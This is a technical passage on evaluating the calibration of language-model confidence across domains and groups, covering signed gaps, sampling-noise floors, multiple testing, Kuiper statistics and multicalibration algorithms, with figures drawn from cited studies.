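Yan and Guo's results show how far these scores can diverge on real data. Their smallest model had a pooled ECE of 0.0027, but its ECE was 0.011 on medical questions, 0.017 on general ones, 0.025 on financial ones and 0.041 on legal ones. Weighting these by the number of questions gives a within-domain ECE of about 0.014, five times the pooled value. Macro-ECE is about 0.023. The legal error hardly affects within-domain ECE because legal questions made up under 2% of the scored questions, while medical ones made up 65.6%. All of these errors are small in absolute terms, and someone using the model for legal questions would probably not notice a 4-point error. But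 the pooled ECE understates the legal error by a factor of 15, and Yan and Guo recommend reporting ECE for each domain as well as for the pool.

Like pooled ECE, these scores can all be zero even when confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, as when a model states its average accuracy in a domain as its confidence in every answer there. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder case on 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. After a calibration step, stated confidence stayed near 28% and had an ECE of 0.037. Consensus-based confidence had a higher ECE, 0.070, but a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, because it separated right answers from wrong ones much better. A report by domain should therefore include each domain's AUROC alongside its ECE.

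### Why the sign has to be reported

Suppose every gap in the table had the opposite sign. The model would still give 80% confidence everywhere, but it would be right on 86% of casual questions, 72% of medical ones, 68% of legal ones and 72% of financial ones, which is again 800 correct answers out of 1,000. Pooled ECE would still be 0, within-domain ECE 0.072, macro-ECE 0.085 and worst-domain ECE 0.12. Only the signed gaps would show that this model is underconfident on casual questions and overconfident on professional ones, which is the reverse of what the satisfaction-and-liability hypothesis predicts and much more dangerous for a patient.

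Readers who see only an absolute score may guess the wrong direction of the error. Laya's published documentation reports an ECE of 0.213 in a way that suggests overconfidence. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) independently measured a mean confidence of 55.3% and an accuracy of 76.7%, a signed gap of −21.4 points. The size of the error roughly matched the documentation, but the model was underconfident, so lowering its confidence would have made its calibration worse.

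ECE in that test was 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 bins. Every bin was underconfident, and when all bins err in the same direction, ECE equals the size of the signed gap however the evaluator chooses the bins. An ECE larger than the size of the gap means a domain contains errors in both directions at different confidence levels. Khan and Misri found this on questions that asked Laya for a rating, where the gap was +8 points and ECE was 0.137. But there were only 89 such questions, and an ECE of that size was within the range they expected by chance.

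Michael and colleagues computed a signed gap for each question set. For example, the models they tested tended to be overconfident on logical reasoning and on detecting made-up statements. A table of ECEs would not show the direction of these errors.

### Gender-ECE

Some researchers have built a summary score for one particular split. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, proposed Gender-ECE to measure how well language models are calibrated when they choose between male and female pronouns. It is a macro-ECE with two groups:

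$$\text{Gender-ECE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{male}} + \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{female}})$$

One study compared the probabilities that six open models assigned to "him" and "her" in sentences about people in various occupations. A model's choice counted as correct if it matched the pronoun that human annotators considered stereotypical for the sentence, so accuracy here means agreement with a human bias.

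Gender-ECE groups sentences by the pronoun the model chose and averages the two groups' ECEs equally, regardless of group size. On one of the three datasets, Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 0.330 when it chose the male pronoun and 0.204 when it chose the female one, so its Gender-ECE was 0.267. Its pooled ECE was 0.327, which is so close to the male figure that it implies the model chose the male pronoun almost every time.

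When Sabir and colleagues grouped the same sentences by the annotators' label instead, the comparison reversed. Gemma's ECE was 0.056 on sentences labelled male and 0.901 on those labelled female. A model that confidently chooses the male pronoun almost every time is right on nearly all the sentences labelled male and wrong on nearly all those labelled female. The figures therefore mostly measure the model's preference for male pronouns, just as the figures for benign and harmful texts in *Safety-Flag* mostly measure a tendency to flag. Anyone who reports that a model is worse calibrated for women has to specify which grouping they used.

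### Mixed, mislabelled and broad domains

Many questions belong to more than one domain. Whether therapy costs are tax-deductible, for example, is a question about health, law and money. Mohseni and Spanakis examined 972 real conversations in which users sought legal guidance and found that 25.3% covered more than one legal topic. They counted tax law and personal finance as legal topics, and these were the main topic of 159 conversations. Another evaluator could reasonably label those 159 as financial, so two reports on the same model's "legal" calibration might cover quite different questions.

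An evaluator can assign each question one main domain, as Mohseni and Spanakis do with topics. The domains' shares of questions then add up to one, which the formula for within-domain ECE requires. Putting mixed questions in a separate domain avoids forcing a choice and shows whether calibration differs on them. Counting a question in every domain it touches creates overlapping groups, which multicalibration handles.

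Wrong labels usually make domains look more alike than they are. Suppose the labelling model in the four-domain example puts 60 of the 600 casual questions into the medical domain, and that these have the same 74% accuracy as the rest. The medical domain then has 260 answers, and its gap shrinks from −8 to −4.8 points. Within-domain ECE falls from 0.072 to 0.065. Labelling errors can also make a gap appear where there is none. If the labelling model tends to label hard questions as medical and easy ones as casual, the medical answers will look less accurate than they are.

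When labels are uncertain, an evaluator can use probabilities in place of single labels. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) describes this for demographic groups, where analysts often have to infer race from names and addresses. A question with a 70% chance of being medical would count as 0.7 of a medical question. This accounts for the uncertainty but doesn't remove the dilution. For example, if the gap is −8 points for medical questions and +6 for casual ones, 100 questions that each have a 70% chance of being medical and a 30% chance of being casual would give a weighted gap of −3.8 points for both domains. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested an estimator that uses such probabilities on 30,162 census records with known groups. For the income comparison that the data could estimate best, the estimator gave a disparity of 0.034, against 0.028 from the true labels. Its standard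 error was 0.017, so the uncertain labels left a wide margin of error even with that many records.

Opposite errors can also cancel inside a domain that is too broad. *Safety Nudges* first sorted conversations using an established list of 24 topics, which groups legal and financial advice under "How-To Advice" with every other kind of practical instruction. It needed a second pass to separate them. An evaluator using only the first pass could not have measured legal calibration.

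Khan and Misri found opposite gaps inside their largest group, the questions with three to five options. Overall, the group was underconfident by 5 points, but the gap ranged from −22 points on Japanese questions to +15 on Arabic ones. Some of that range is probably chance, because the multilingual test had only 322 questions across twelve languages. In a firmer example from Yan and Guo, their largest model had an ECE of 0.029 on general questions, but 0.226 on the 3,151 of those questions that came from the product catalogue, about 3% of the domain. Splitting a broad domain further can expose such errors, but leaves fewer answers in each part.

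### Calibration along a continuous variable

Some characteristics, such as a patient's age or the length of a question, have no natural groups. For these, Kelly and Smyth propose variable-based calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy at each value $v$ of a variable:

$$\mathrm{VCE}(v) = \bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}(v) - \text{mean confidence}(v)\,\bigr|$$

Averaging this over all cases gives the variable-based expected calibration error (VECE). In practice, the calculation sorts the cases into ten equally large bins by the variable, whereas ordinary ECE sorts them by confidence.

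Their main example is a neural network that predicts cardiovascular disease from patient records. They first corrected its confidence with Platt scaling, which passes the model's scores through a fitted S-shaped curve. On 15,000 test records, its ECE was then 0.74% and its reliability diagram lay almost on the diagonal, but its VECE for age was 2.04%. The model was underconfident by 5 points or more for younger patients and overconfident for older ones. At age 45, it was underconfident by about 3 points, with accuracy of about 79% and mean confidence of 76%.

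Kelly and Smyth draw the plot by recording, for each patient, whether the prediction was wrong and the model's predicted chance of error, which is one minus its confidence. They then smooth both quantities over age with local regression, which fits a simple curve to the cases near each age, and add 95% confidence bands. The model is underconfident at ages where the actual error curve lies below the predicted one and overconfident where it lies above, so the plot shows the direction of miscalibration, which VECE discards.

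The errors were much larger in a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Before any correction, the model was overconfident at every age, so ECE and VECE were both 20.67%. The best standard correction reduced ECE to 1.65% but left VECE at 9.59%, because the model was still overconfident about people aged 35 to 65 and had become underconfident about everyone else. But a variable doesn't always reveal hidden errors. When Kelly and Smyth studied a language model that classifies restaurant and shop reviews as positive or negative, VECE for review length was 0.37% after correction, below the ECE of 1.73%.

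VECE can also help an evaluator decide which variables to examine. In the census model, years of education had the highest VECE, at 9.95%, and weekly working hours had 7.94%. Kelly and Smyth looked at one variable at a time, though, and note that combinations still need study. A model could have no average error at any age or for either sex, yet still be overconfident about older women and underconfident about older men.

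## Telling a real domain gap from sampling noise

A domain with few answers can look miscalibrated by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, a sample of ten answers will have exactly eight correct only about 30% of the time. ECE counts these chance deviations as error in either direction, so splitting answers by domain raises the score even for a perfectly calibrated model. The signed gap doesn't have this bias and can be estimated from far fewer answers.

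### Why small samples make ECE too high

Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers in one domain, all with confidence near 80%, and the evaluator sorts them by confidence into ten bins of ten. The standard deviation of each bin's accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 10} = 0.126$, and the average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times that, or 0.10. The expected ECE is therefore about 0.10, although the model's true ECE is 0.

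With $N$ answers in $B$ equally filled bins and an accuracy of $p$, the expected ECE of a calibrated model is roughly

$$0.8\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{B/N}$$

At 80% accuracy and with ten bins, it takes about 2,500 answers per domain to reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) caused by sampling noise alone to 0.02. Using more bins increases this error. When Khan and Misri recomputed Laya's macro-ECE with different numbers of equal-width bins, it rose from 0.133 with five bins to 0.156 with twenty.

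Suppose the evaluator has four such domains. The pool contains 400 answers, so its expected ECE is 0.05, while within-domain ECE is still about 0.10. The difference of 0.05 is entirely noise, though it looks like opposite errors cancelling in the pool. To check, an evaluator can shuffle the domain labels among answers in the same confidence bin and recompute within-domain ECE several hundred times. If the real labels give a higher value than nearly all the shuffled ones, the domains probably do differ.

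The bias is smaller when the real errors are large. If a bin's true gap is +30 points, noise makes the measured gap larger or smaller but rarely changes its sign, so the deviations average out. Sabir and colleagues drew 100 random subsets at each of several sizes from 771 sentences and measured the ECE of an open model, DeepSeek-8B. The mean ECE was 0.263 with 50 sentences and 0.240 with 500, a modest bias because the model was badly calibrated. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but 0.008 is somewhat too low because subsets of 500 from the same 771 sentences overlap heavily.

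Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) measured ECE with different amounts of written reasoning, using about 40 to 50 valid answers per condition. At the medium amount, ECE was 0.050, with a standard deviation of 0.049 across runs. The paper does not claim that this differs from the 0.044 it measured with no reasoning.

### How many answers a signed gap needs

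In the signed gap, lucky and unlucky answers offset each other, so a calibrated model has an expected gap of zero at any sample size. The standard error measures how much the gap varies from sample to sample. For a calibrated model with confidences $c_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i(1-c_i)}$$

For 100 answers at 80% confidence, the standard error of the accuracy is 4 points. Evaluators commonly treat a gap as real if it is at least two standard errors from zero, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. A 5-point gap meets that threshold if the standard error is at most 2.5 points, which takes at least (0.8 × 0.2) / 0.025² = 256 answers.

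Even 256 answers would miss a true gap of 5 points about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below 5 as above it. An 80% chance of detecting the gap takes about twice as many:

| True gap | Answers for two standard errors | Answers for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 64 | about 130 |
| 5 points | 256 | about 520 |
| 2 points | 1,600 | about 3,200 |

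Showing that two domains differ takes fewer answers than showing that their errors are opposite. If a model is overconfident by 5 points on casual questions and underconfident by 5 on medical ones, the 10-point difference reaches two standard errors with 128 answers in each domain. But the same difference could also mean that the model is calibrated in one domain and off by 10 points in the other. To show that the errors are opposite, an evaluation needs each domain's error to be two standard errors from zero, which takes 256 answers in each domain.

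### The chance floor

An evaluator can compare each domain's ECE with a chance floor, the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get from sampling noise. To estimate the floor, the evaluator keeps every confidence and simulates whether each answer is correct, so an answer at 80% confidence is correct with probability 0.8. Repeating the simulation hundreds of times and calculating ECE each time shows how large an ECE can arise from noise alone.

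Khan and Misri ran 300 such simulations for each type of question and took the 95th percentile as the floor:

| Type of question | Questions | Mean confidence | Chance floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 options | 681 | 63% | 0.052 |
| 11 or more options | 270 | 95% | 0.036 |
| Rating | 89 | 67% | 0.138 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 84% | 0.195 |

The floor is lower for 270 questions than for 681 because outcomes vary less when confidence is near 100%. The variance $c(1-c)$ is about 0.05 at 95% confidence and 0.23 at 63%. A floor calculated for one domain therefore can't be used for another, even if both have the same number of answers.

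On the 681 questions, Laya's ECE of 0.054 was barely above the floor. Its signed gap of −5.4 points is stronger evidence of miscalibration, because it is three standard errors (about 1.8 points each) from zero. On the 25 yes-or-no questions, ECE was 0.154, below the floor. But 25 answers are too few to reliably detect even a 10-point error, so this result doesn't show that Laya is calibrated on them.

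A floor can also be an average instead of a 95th percentile. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models like Laya, averages the ECE over 200 simulations and divides the measured ECE by that average. A calibrated model has an average ratio of 1, but its ratio can reach about 1.5 by chance. An ECE slightly above this kind of floor is unremarkable, so a report has to specify which floor it uses. Subtracting either floor from the measured ECE would not give the true ECE, because noise adds less to the ECE when the real gaps are large.

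### Questions that share a source

The standard errors and floors so far assume that answers are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. If each passage has $m$ questions and the errors on them have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent questions. With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so detecting a 5-point gap takes about 720 answers instead of 256.

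Evaluators can account for this with a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole passages instead of individual questions. Yan and Guo drew source records with replacement within each domain 2,000 times, keeping all the questions from a record together. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. One reading-comprehension dataset in their general domain has 3,048 questions from only 299 records.

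Clustering raised the standard error of general-domain accuracy from 0.14 points to between 0.59 and 0.65, a factor of 4.2 to 4.6. The 96,922 general questions therefore provided only as much information about accuracy as about 5,000 independent ones. In law, where most records supplied few questions, the standard error grew by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4. These factors apply to accuracy and may be smaller for the signed gap if the model lowers its confidence on difficult passages.

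Even with thousands of questions, a domain's ECE can be uncertain. Yan and Guo's interval for their largest model's legal ECE ran from about 1.7% to 3.5% on 4,300 questions. The measured value, 2.0%, is near the bottom because resampling adds more noise to already noisy bin accuracies, which raises ECE further. Yan and Guo therefore interpret ECE intervals only when comparing models on the same resamples, where much of the upward shift should cancel. With their 15 bins, noise alone could give a calibrated model an average ECE of up to about 2% on this many independent questions. The largest model's legal ECE may therefore be mostly noise, but noise is a less plausible explanation for the smallest model's 4.1%.

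The same problem arises when an evaluator samples several answers to each question. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the unit of sampling, because answers to one prompt often share the same mistake. An evaluator who collects 50 answers to each of 20 medical questions therefore has a sample of 20 questions.

### Testing many domains

If an evaluator tests a model in 20 domains at the 5% level, and the model is calibrated in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Yan and Guo compared the accuracy of models of different sizes on 55 datasets without correcting for the number of tests. They expected about three differences to appear by chance and advised treating small declines as leads to investigate.

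Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With four domains, each gap has to be about 2.5 standard errors from zero instead of two, so detecting a 5-point gap takes 400 answers per domain instead of 256. With 57 subjects, it takes about 710. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and can detect more real gaps. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Sharma and colleagues use Holm's method for their accuracy comparisons.

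An evaluator with a specific hypothesis can run fewer tests by pooling domains. For example, the satisfaction-and-liability hypothesis predicts underconfidence in medicine, law and finance. If each domain has 100 answers and a gap of −5 points, no single gap reaches two standard errors, but the gap over all 300 answers does. The evaluator has to choose which domains to pool before seeing the results, and opposite errors among the three domains could still cancel.

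### Partial pooling

Among many small domains, the one with the largest measured gap usually owes part of it to luck. Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each domain's gap towards the average of all the domains, with small domains moving the most. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between domains, $g_d$ the measured gap in domain $d$, $\mathrm{SE}_d$ its standard error and $\bar g$ the average gap, the estimate is

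$$\hat g_d = w_d\, g_d + (1-w_d)\,\bar g, \qquad w_d = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}_d^2}$$

Suppose the true gaps have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, and one domain has a measured gap of −12 points. With 25 answers at 80% confidence, the standard error is 8 points, so the measured gap gets a weight of 0.28 and the estimated true gap is −3.4 points. With 400 answers, the standard error is 2 points and the estimate is −10.3 points.

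Partial pooling works best with many similar domains. With only four, the data provide little information about $\tau$, and a poor estimate of it can shrink the gaps far too much or hardly at all. If most domains are casual and the few professional ones are small, partial pooling will also pull the professional gaps towards the casual average, which could hide the opposite errors the evaluator is looking for. Evaluators should therefore report the measured gaps alongside the pooled estimates.

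### Debiased estimators

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes subtracting the expected noise from each bin. This works best for a version of ECE that squares the gaps instead of taking absolute values:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}_b(1-\mathrm{acc}_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

For a calibrated model, the two terms in each bin are equal on average, so the expected result is zero, though any one result can be negative. Removing the bias still leaves noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.007 for 100 answers split across ten bins. A model that is overconfident by 8 points in every bin has a true value of 0.0064, which is too small to distinguish from zero. But its signed gap on the same answers would be two standard errors from zero.

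The correction for absolute gaps is to simulate extra noise in each bin's accuracy, measure how much this raises ECE, and subtract the increase from the original ECE. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* calls this a heuristic. In the 100-answer example, where the model's true ECE is zero, the extra noise raises the expected ECE from 0.10 to about 0.14. Subtracting the 0.04 increase from 0.10 still leaves about 0.06.

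The choice of bins also affects the bias. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of answers than with bins of equal width. It also compared several corrections and found that the most effective one varied with the circumstances.

A debiased ECE close to zero does not establish that a model is calibrated. *T-Cal* (2022) compared debiased values with the results of a formal calibration test on image classifiers and found no clear relation between them. Uncorrected ECE is worse for testing, because tests based on it reject calibrated models too often, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. The debiased value should be reported with a confidence interval, and *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives one for the squared ECE.

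### Smooth ECE and cumulative differences

With fixed bins, a tiny change in confidence can move an answer across a bin edge and change ECE abruptly. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) propose smooth ECE, which avoids this. It averages each answer's error with the errors of answers at similar confidence levels, giving closer ones more weight, and then computes ECE from the smoothed errors. Smooth ECE is useful for models whose stated confidences often fall exactly on bin edges. It still takes absolute values, so sampling noise can raise it in small domains, which therefore still need a chance floor.

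Cumulative statistics need neither bins nor smoothing. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence, divided by the number of answers:

$$C_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{j}(y_i - c_i), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

The running total rises where the model is underconfident and falls where it is overconfident. The Kuiper statistic is the total's highest value minus its lowest. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) shows that this equals the largest absolute total error over any range of confidence. If a model is overconfident by 10 points throughout, the Kuiper statistic is 0.10. If it is underconfident by 10 points on the less confident half of its answers and overconfident by 10 on the other half, the signed gap is 0 but the Kuiper statistic is 0.05.

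A calibrated model's expected Kuiper statistic is at most about 1.6 times the standard error of the signed gap. For 100 answers at 80% confidence, this bound is 0.064, compared with an expected ECE of about 0.10 in ten bins. In large samples, the statistic exceeds 2.5 standard errors about 5% of the time by chance. A uniform gap of 5 points therefore takes about 400 answers to reach the threshold, compared with 256 for the signed gap. The Kuiper statistic needs more answers, but it can also detect errors that change direction within a domain.

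The method assumes that every answer has a different confidence, but language models repeat a few round numbers. The order of answers with the same confidence is arbitrary and can inflate the statistic, so the evaluator should read the running total only after the last answer at each confidence value.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, extend the Kuiper statistic to many groups. They compute the statistic $D_k$ for each group $k$ and for the whole population, $k=0$, and weight each according to how noisy it is:

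$$M = \max_k \; D_k\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of the signed gap in group $k$ if the model is calibrated. Small groups have large standard errors and so get less weight.

An experiment on 134,094 Californian households shows why the weights matter. Guy and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a household has a tablet computer, then corrected its probabilities. The correction reduced the Kuiper statistic for the whole test set from 0.057 to 0.004, and $M$ from 0.057 to 0.017. But the largest unweighted statistic among up to 1,000 groups rose from 0.41 to 0.53. That maximum came from tiny groups, where the statistic would have been about 0.2 even for a calibrated model.

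$M$ is less suitable for finding a serious error in a small domain. If legal questions make up 1% of a benchmark and have similar confidences to the rest, their standard error is ten times that of the whole benchmark. A legal error of 30 points then counts as only 3, so a moderate error in the whole population can hide it. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that $M$ reveals errors in small groups only once the larger ones are well calibrated. Evaluators who care about particular domains should therefore report $D_k$ and $D_k/\sigma_k$ for each one.

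### Which measure to use with few labelled answers

With fewer than about 250 labelled answers in a domain, evaluators should report the signed gap, its interval and the number of answers, but not ECE. With a few hundred, they can add the Kuiper statistic to check for errors in both directions, and a reliability diagram with three or four equally filled bins to locate them. ECE becomes more useful with thousands of answers, but even with 1,000 answers at 80% accuracy and only five bins, noise alone gives a calibrated model an ECE of about 0.02. For large domains, ECE is still worth reporting with a chance floor because it is easy to compare with published results, though Guy and colleagues would drop it altogether because wide bins hide errors and narrow ones add noise.

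In very small domains, the standard error should be computed from the model's confidences, as in the formula for the signed gap, not from the observed accuracy. Laya got 24 of its 25 yes-or-no questions right with a mean confidence of 84.3%, a gap of −11.7 points. A calibrated model that gave every answer 84.3% confidence would get at least 24 right about 8% of the time. The standard error computed from the observed accuracy of 96% is only 3.9 points, which makes the gap look highly significant.

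## Multicalibration: checking many overlapping groups at once

If a parent asks an assistant, "my toddler ate one of my heart pills, is that bad?", the question is medical, casually worded and about a child. A report with one calibration gap per domain counts it only as medical. The evaluator could add a gap for casually worded questions and another for questions about children, but opposite errors can cancel within these groups too.

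Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all with 80% confidence. On the 600 questions that aren't medical, it is calibrated however they are worded and whoever they concern. The 400 medical questions fall into four kinds, with 100 of each:

| Signed gap on medical questions | Casual wording | Formal wording | Both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a child | +12 points | −12 points | 0 |
| About an adult | −12 points | +12 points | 0 |
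| Both ages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking one label at a time finds no error, even though medical answers to parents who ask casually are overconfident by 12 points. The error appears only when labels are combined, and there can be a great many combinations. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 77,520 ways to choose four and fix their values. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated on all such groups at once.

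### The definition

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness for predictions about people. They describe a lender that predicts the same low chance of repaying a loan for every member of a poor community. If that prediction equals the community's average repayment rate, the lender is calibrated on the community as a whole but turns away the members who would have repaid.

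For a language model, a group $S$ is a set of answers, $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $p_i$ is its true chance of being correct. The model is multicalibrated on a class of groups $\mathcal{C}$, with tolerance $\alpha$, if

$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,c_i - p_i \;\big|\; i \in S,\; c_i = v\,\bigr]\Bigr| \le \alpha \qquad \text{for every group } S \in \mathcal{C} \text{ and every confidence } v$$

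A cell is the set of answers in group $S$ with confidence $v$, and the expression between the absolute value bars is its signed gap. A tolerance of 0.05 allows a gap of 5 percentage points in either direction.

Very small groups and cells are exempt because they contain too few answers to measure their gaps. Every group in the class must contain at least a share $\gamma$ of the data, and the definition lets the evaluator leave out up to a share $\alpha$ of the answers in each group. In practice, the evaluator sorts confidences into bins of width $\lambda$ and skips any cell that holds less than a share $\alpha\lambda$ of its group. With a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.05$ and ten bins, each skipped cell holds less than 0.5% of the group, so the skipped cells together hold less than 5%. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) drops the allowance for leaving answers out and requires calibration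 on the whole group, because applying the definition literally would mean testing every possible way of leaving answers out.

This tolerance is the same for large and small groups. Some later definitions allow larger gaps for small groups, including those in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* and in *MCGrad*, by Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025). Under both, the gap allowed for a group with 1% of the data is roughly ten times the gap allowed for the whole population. A model can therefore meet these definitions and still be badly miscalibrated on a rare type of question, such as legal questions.

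Multicalibration differs from its weaker relatives in which groups and which confidence levels it covers:

| Property | Where the signed gap has to be near zero |
|---|---|
| Calibration | At every confidence level, over all answers together |
| Subgroup calibration | At every confidence level, in each group on a list |
| Multiaccuracy | Overall, in every group of a large class |
| Multicalibration | At every confidence level, in every group of a large class |

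Subgroup calibration uses the same formula as multicalibration but usually applies it to a short list of separate groups, such as four domains. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply it to every group that a simple rule can pick out from the available information, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. These groups overlap, so correcting the confidence in one group can disturb the calibration of another.

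Multiaccuracy, also called accuracy in expectation, requires only that each group's average confidence be close to its accuracy, so overconfidence at 90% can still offset underconfidence at 70% within a group. It would detect the errors in the medical example, where every answer has the same confidence, provided the class of groups includes the combinations of labels.

### Searching for gaps and correcting them

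Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that makes a model multicalibrated:

1. Compute the signed gap in every sufficiently large cell.
2. Choose a cell whose gap is larger than the tolerance.
3. Subtract that gap from the confidence of every answer in the cell, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat with the new confidences until no cell has a gap larger than the tolerance.

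In the example, the search might first find the casually worded medical questions about children, with a gap of +12 points, and lower their confidence from 80% to 68%. This leaves only questions about adults in the cell of casually worded medical questions with 80% confidence. The cell's gap was zero before the correction and is now −12 points, so the search has to start again. Three more corrections bring the confidence for each kind of medical question to its true accuracy of 68% or 92%.

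To use the result on new questions, a developer has to store the corrections and apply them in their original order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* explains. The order matters because each correction changes the confidences that define later cells.

### Why the search stops

Every correction lowers the Brier score. In a cell with gap $g$, the correction replaces each confidence $c_i$ with $c_i - g$. With a bar for the average over the cell and $y_i$ for the outcome, the squared error in the cell falls by

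$$\overline{(c_i-y_i)^2} - \overline{(c_i-g-y_i)^2} = 2g\,\overline{(c_i-y_i)} - g^2 = 2g^2 - g^2 = g^2$$

because the average of $c_i - y_i$ is the gap itself. If the cell holds a share $w$ of all answers, the Brier score over all answers falls by $w g^2$. Keeping the new confidences between 0 and 1 can only lower it further, since every outcome is 0 or 1.

Each kind of medical question in the example has a share of 0.1 and a gap of 0.12, so each correction lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.12² = 0.00144. The four corrections lower it from 0.16 to about 0.154. Since the score can't fall below zero, at most 111 corrections of this size are possible. With a tolerance, bin width and minimum group size of 0.1 each, the smallest cell that counts has a share of 0.001, and correcting a gap of 0.1 there lowers the score by 0.00001. The search would then stop after at most 16,000 corrections. Hébert-Johnson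 and colleagues prove a larger bound because theirs also allows for errors in the estimated gaps.

Real programs round the confidences after each correction to keep the number of cells manageable, and rounding can raise the score slightly. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) gives this repeated rounding as one reason useful algorithms are hard to design.

The stopping argument also shows that multicalibration needn't make predictions worse. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes, however, that it makes the model more complex, because the final model includes every correction.

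All of this holds for the answers used in the search. If a gap arose by chance, correcting it lowers the Brier score on those answers but raises it on new ones. This risk grows with each round because earlier results determine which cells the algorithm checks next. To limit it, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues restrict what the algorithm learns about the data. The algorithm submits its current mean confidence for a cell. If that is close enough to the cell's accuracy, the algorithm learns only that; otherwise, it receives an approximate value for the accuracy. They borrow this approach from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without exposing individual records.

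### Using the search as a diagnostic

An evaluator who only wants to find errors can run the search and skip the corrections. The search produces a list of cells, each with a description, a signed gap and a number of answers. Because chance inflates the largest gaps, the evaluator should search one half of the answers and measure the gaps again on the other half. In the example, that leaves 50 answers per cell and a standard error of 5.7 points, so a 12-point gap is only just over two standard errors from zero.

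If the evaluator ranks the cells by $w g^2$, the corrections that lower the Brier score most come first, so a 12-point gap in 10% of the answers ranks above a 30-point gap in 1% of them. An evaluator who is worried about legal advice should instead rank by the size of the gap, among cells with enough answers to measure it.

Tax and colleagues use a single score based on the $M$ of Guy and colleagues, which is the largest weighted Kuiper statistic in any group, but express it in standard errors. The score reflects the strongest evidence of miscalibration in any group, not the size of the error. As they point out, a Kuiper statistic of 0.05 could be 20 standard errors in one dataset and 2 in another. The score also tends to rise by chance as the number of groups grows.

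### Making groups from prompts

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, by Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, tests two ways to form groups from prompts, which don't come with recorded attributes such as age.

One way to group prompts is to convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then cluster the embeddings, also taking the model's confidence into account. Another is to have a language model label the questions. Detommaso and colleagues had an open model draw up 23 categories, such as common misconceptions and professional knowledge, and then asked a model which of them each question belonged to. People can understand these labels without inspecting the questions, but labelling takes extra computation for every prompt, and its quality depends on the model that does it.

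They tested four open models with up to 13 billion parameters on six sets of questions, using 80% of each set for fitting and 20% for testing. In the main experiments, they asked each model whether an answer was true or false and took the probability of "True" as its confidence.

The standard search-and-correct algorithm had a worse Brier score than linear scaling on all six question sets. Linear scaling adjusts every confidence with the same two fitted numbers, regardless of group. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, the average Brier score was 0.305 before correction, 0.252 after the standard algorithm and 0.228 after linear scaling. The standard algorithm probably overfitted, since many cells held only a few answers.

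Detommaso and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm. Each cell now contains all of a group's answers up to a given confidence level, or all those above it, instead of only the answers at one level. In principle, correcting these larger cells still corrects the errors at each level, because if the errors up to 70% confidence sum to zero and so do the errors up to 80%, the errors between the two levels must also sum to zero. Inside each cell, the algorithm uses linear scaling instead of a constant shift. It stops when the Brier score on held-out answers stops falling or when the next cell is too small. These changes lowered the Brier score on MMLU to 0.225, and most of the improvement came from the larger cells.

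They also measured the squared calibration error in each of 16 MMLU topics, with groups based on a model's labels. Taking the square root turns their averages over the four models into a typical gap in points:

| Topic | Before correction | Standard algorithm | Linear scaling | Revised algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 35.5 | 20.5 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| Medicine | 25.0 | 14.1 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Business | 25.4 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 8.2 |

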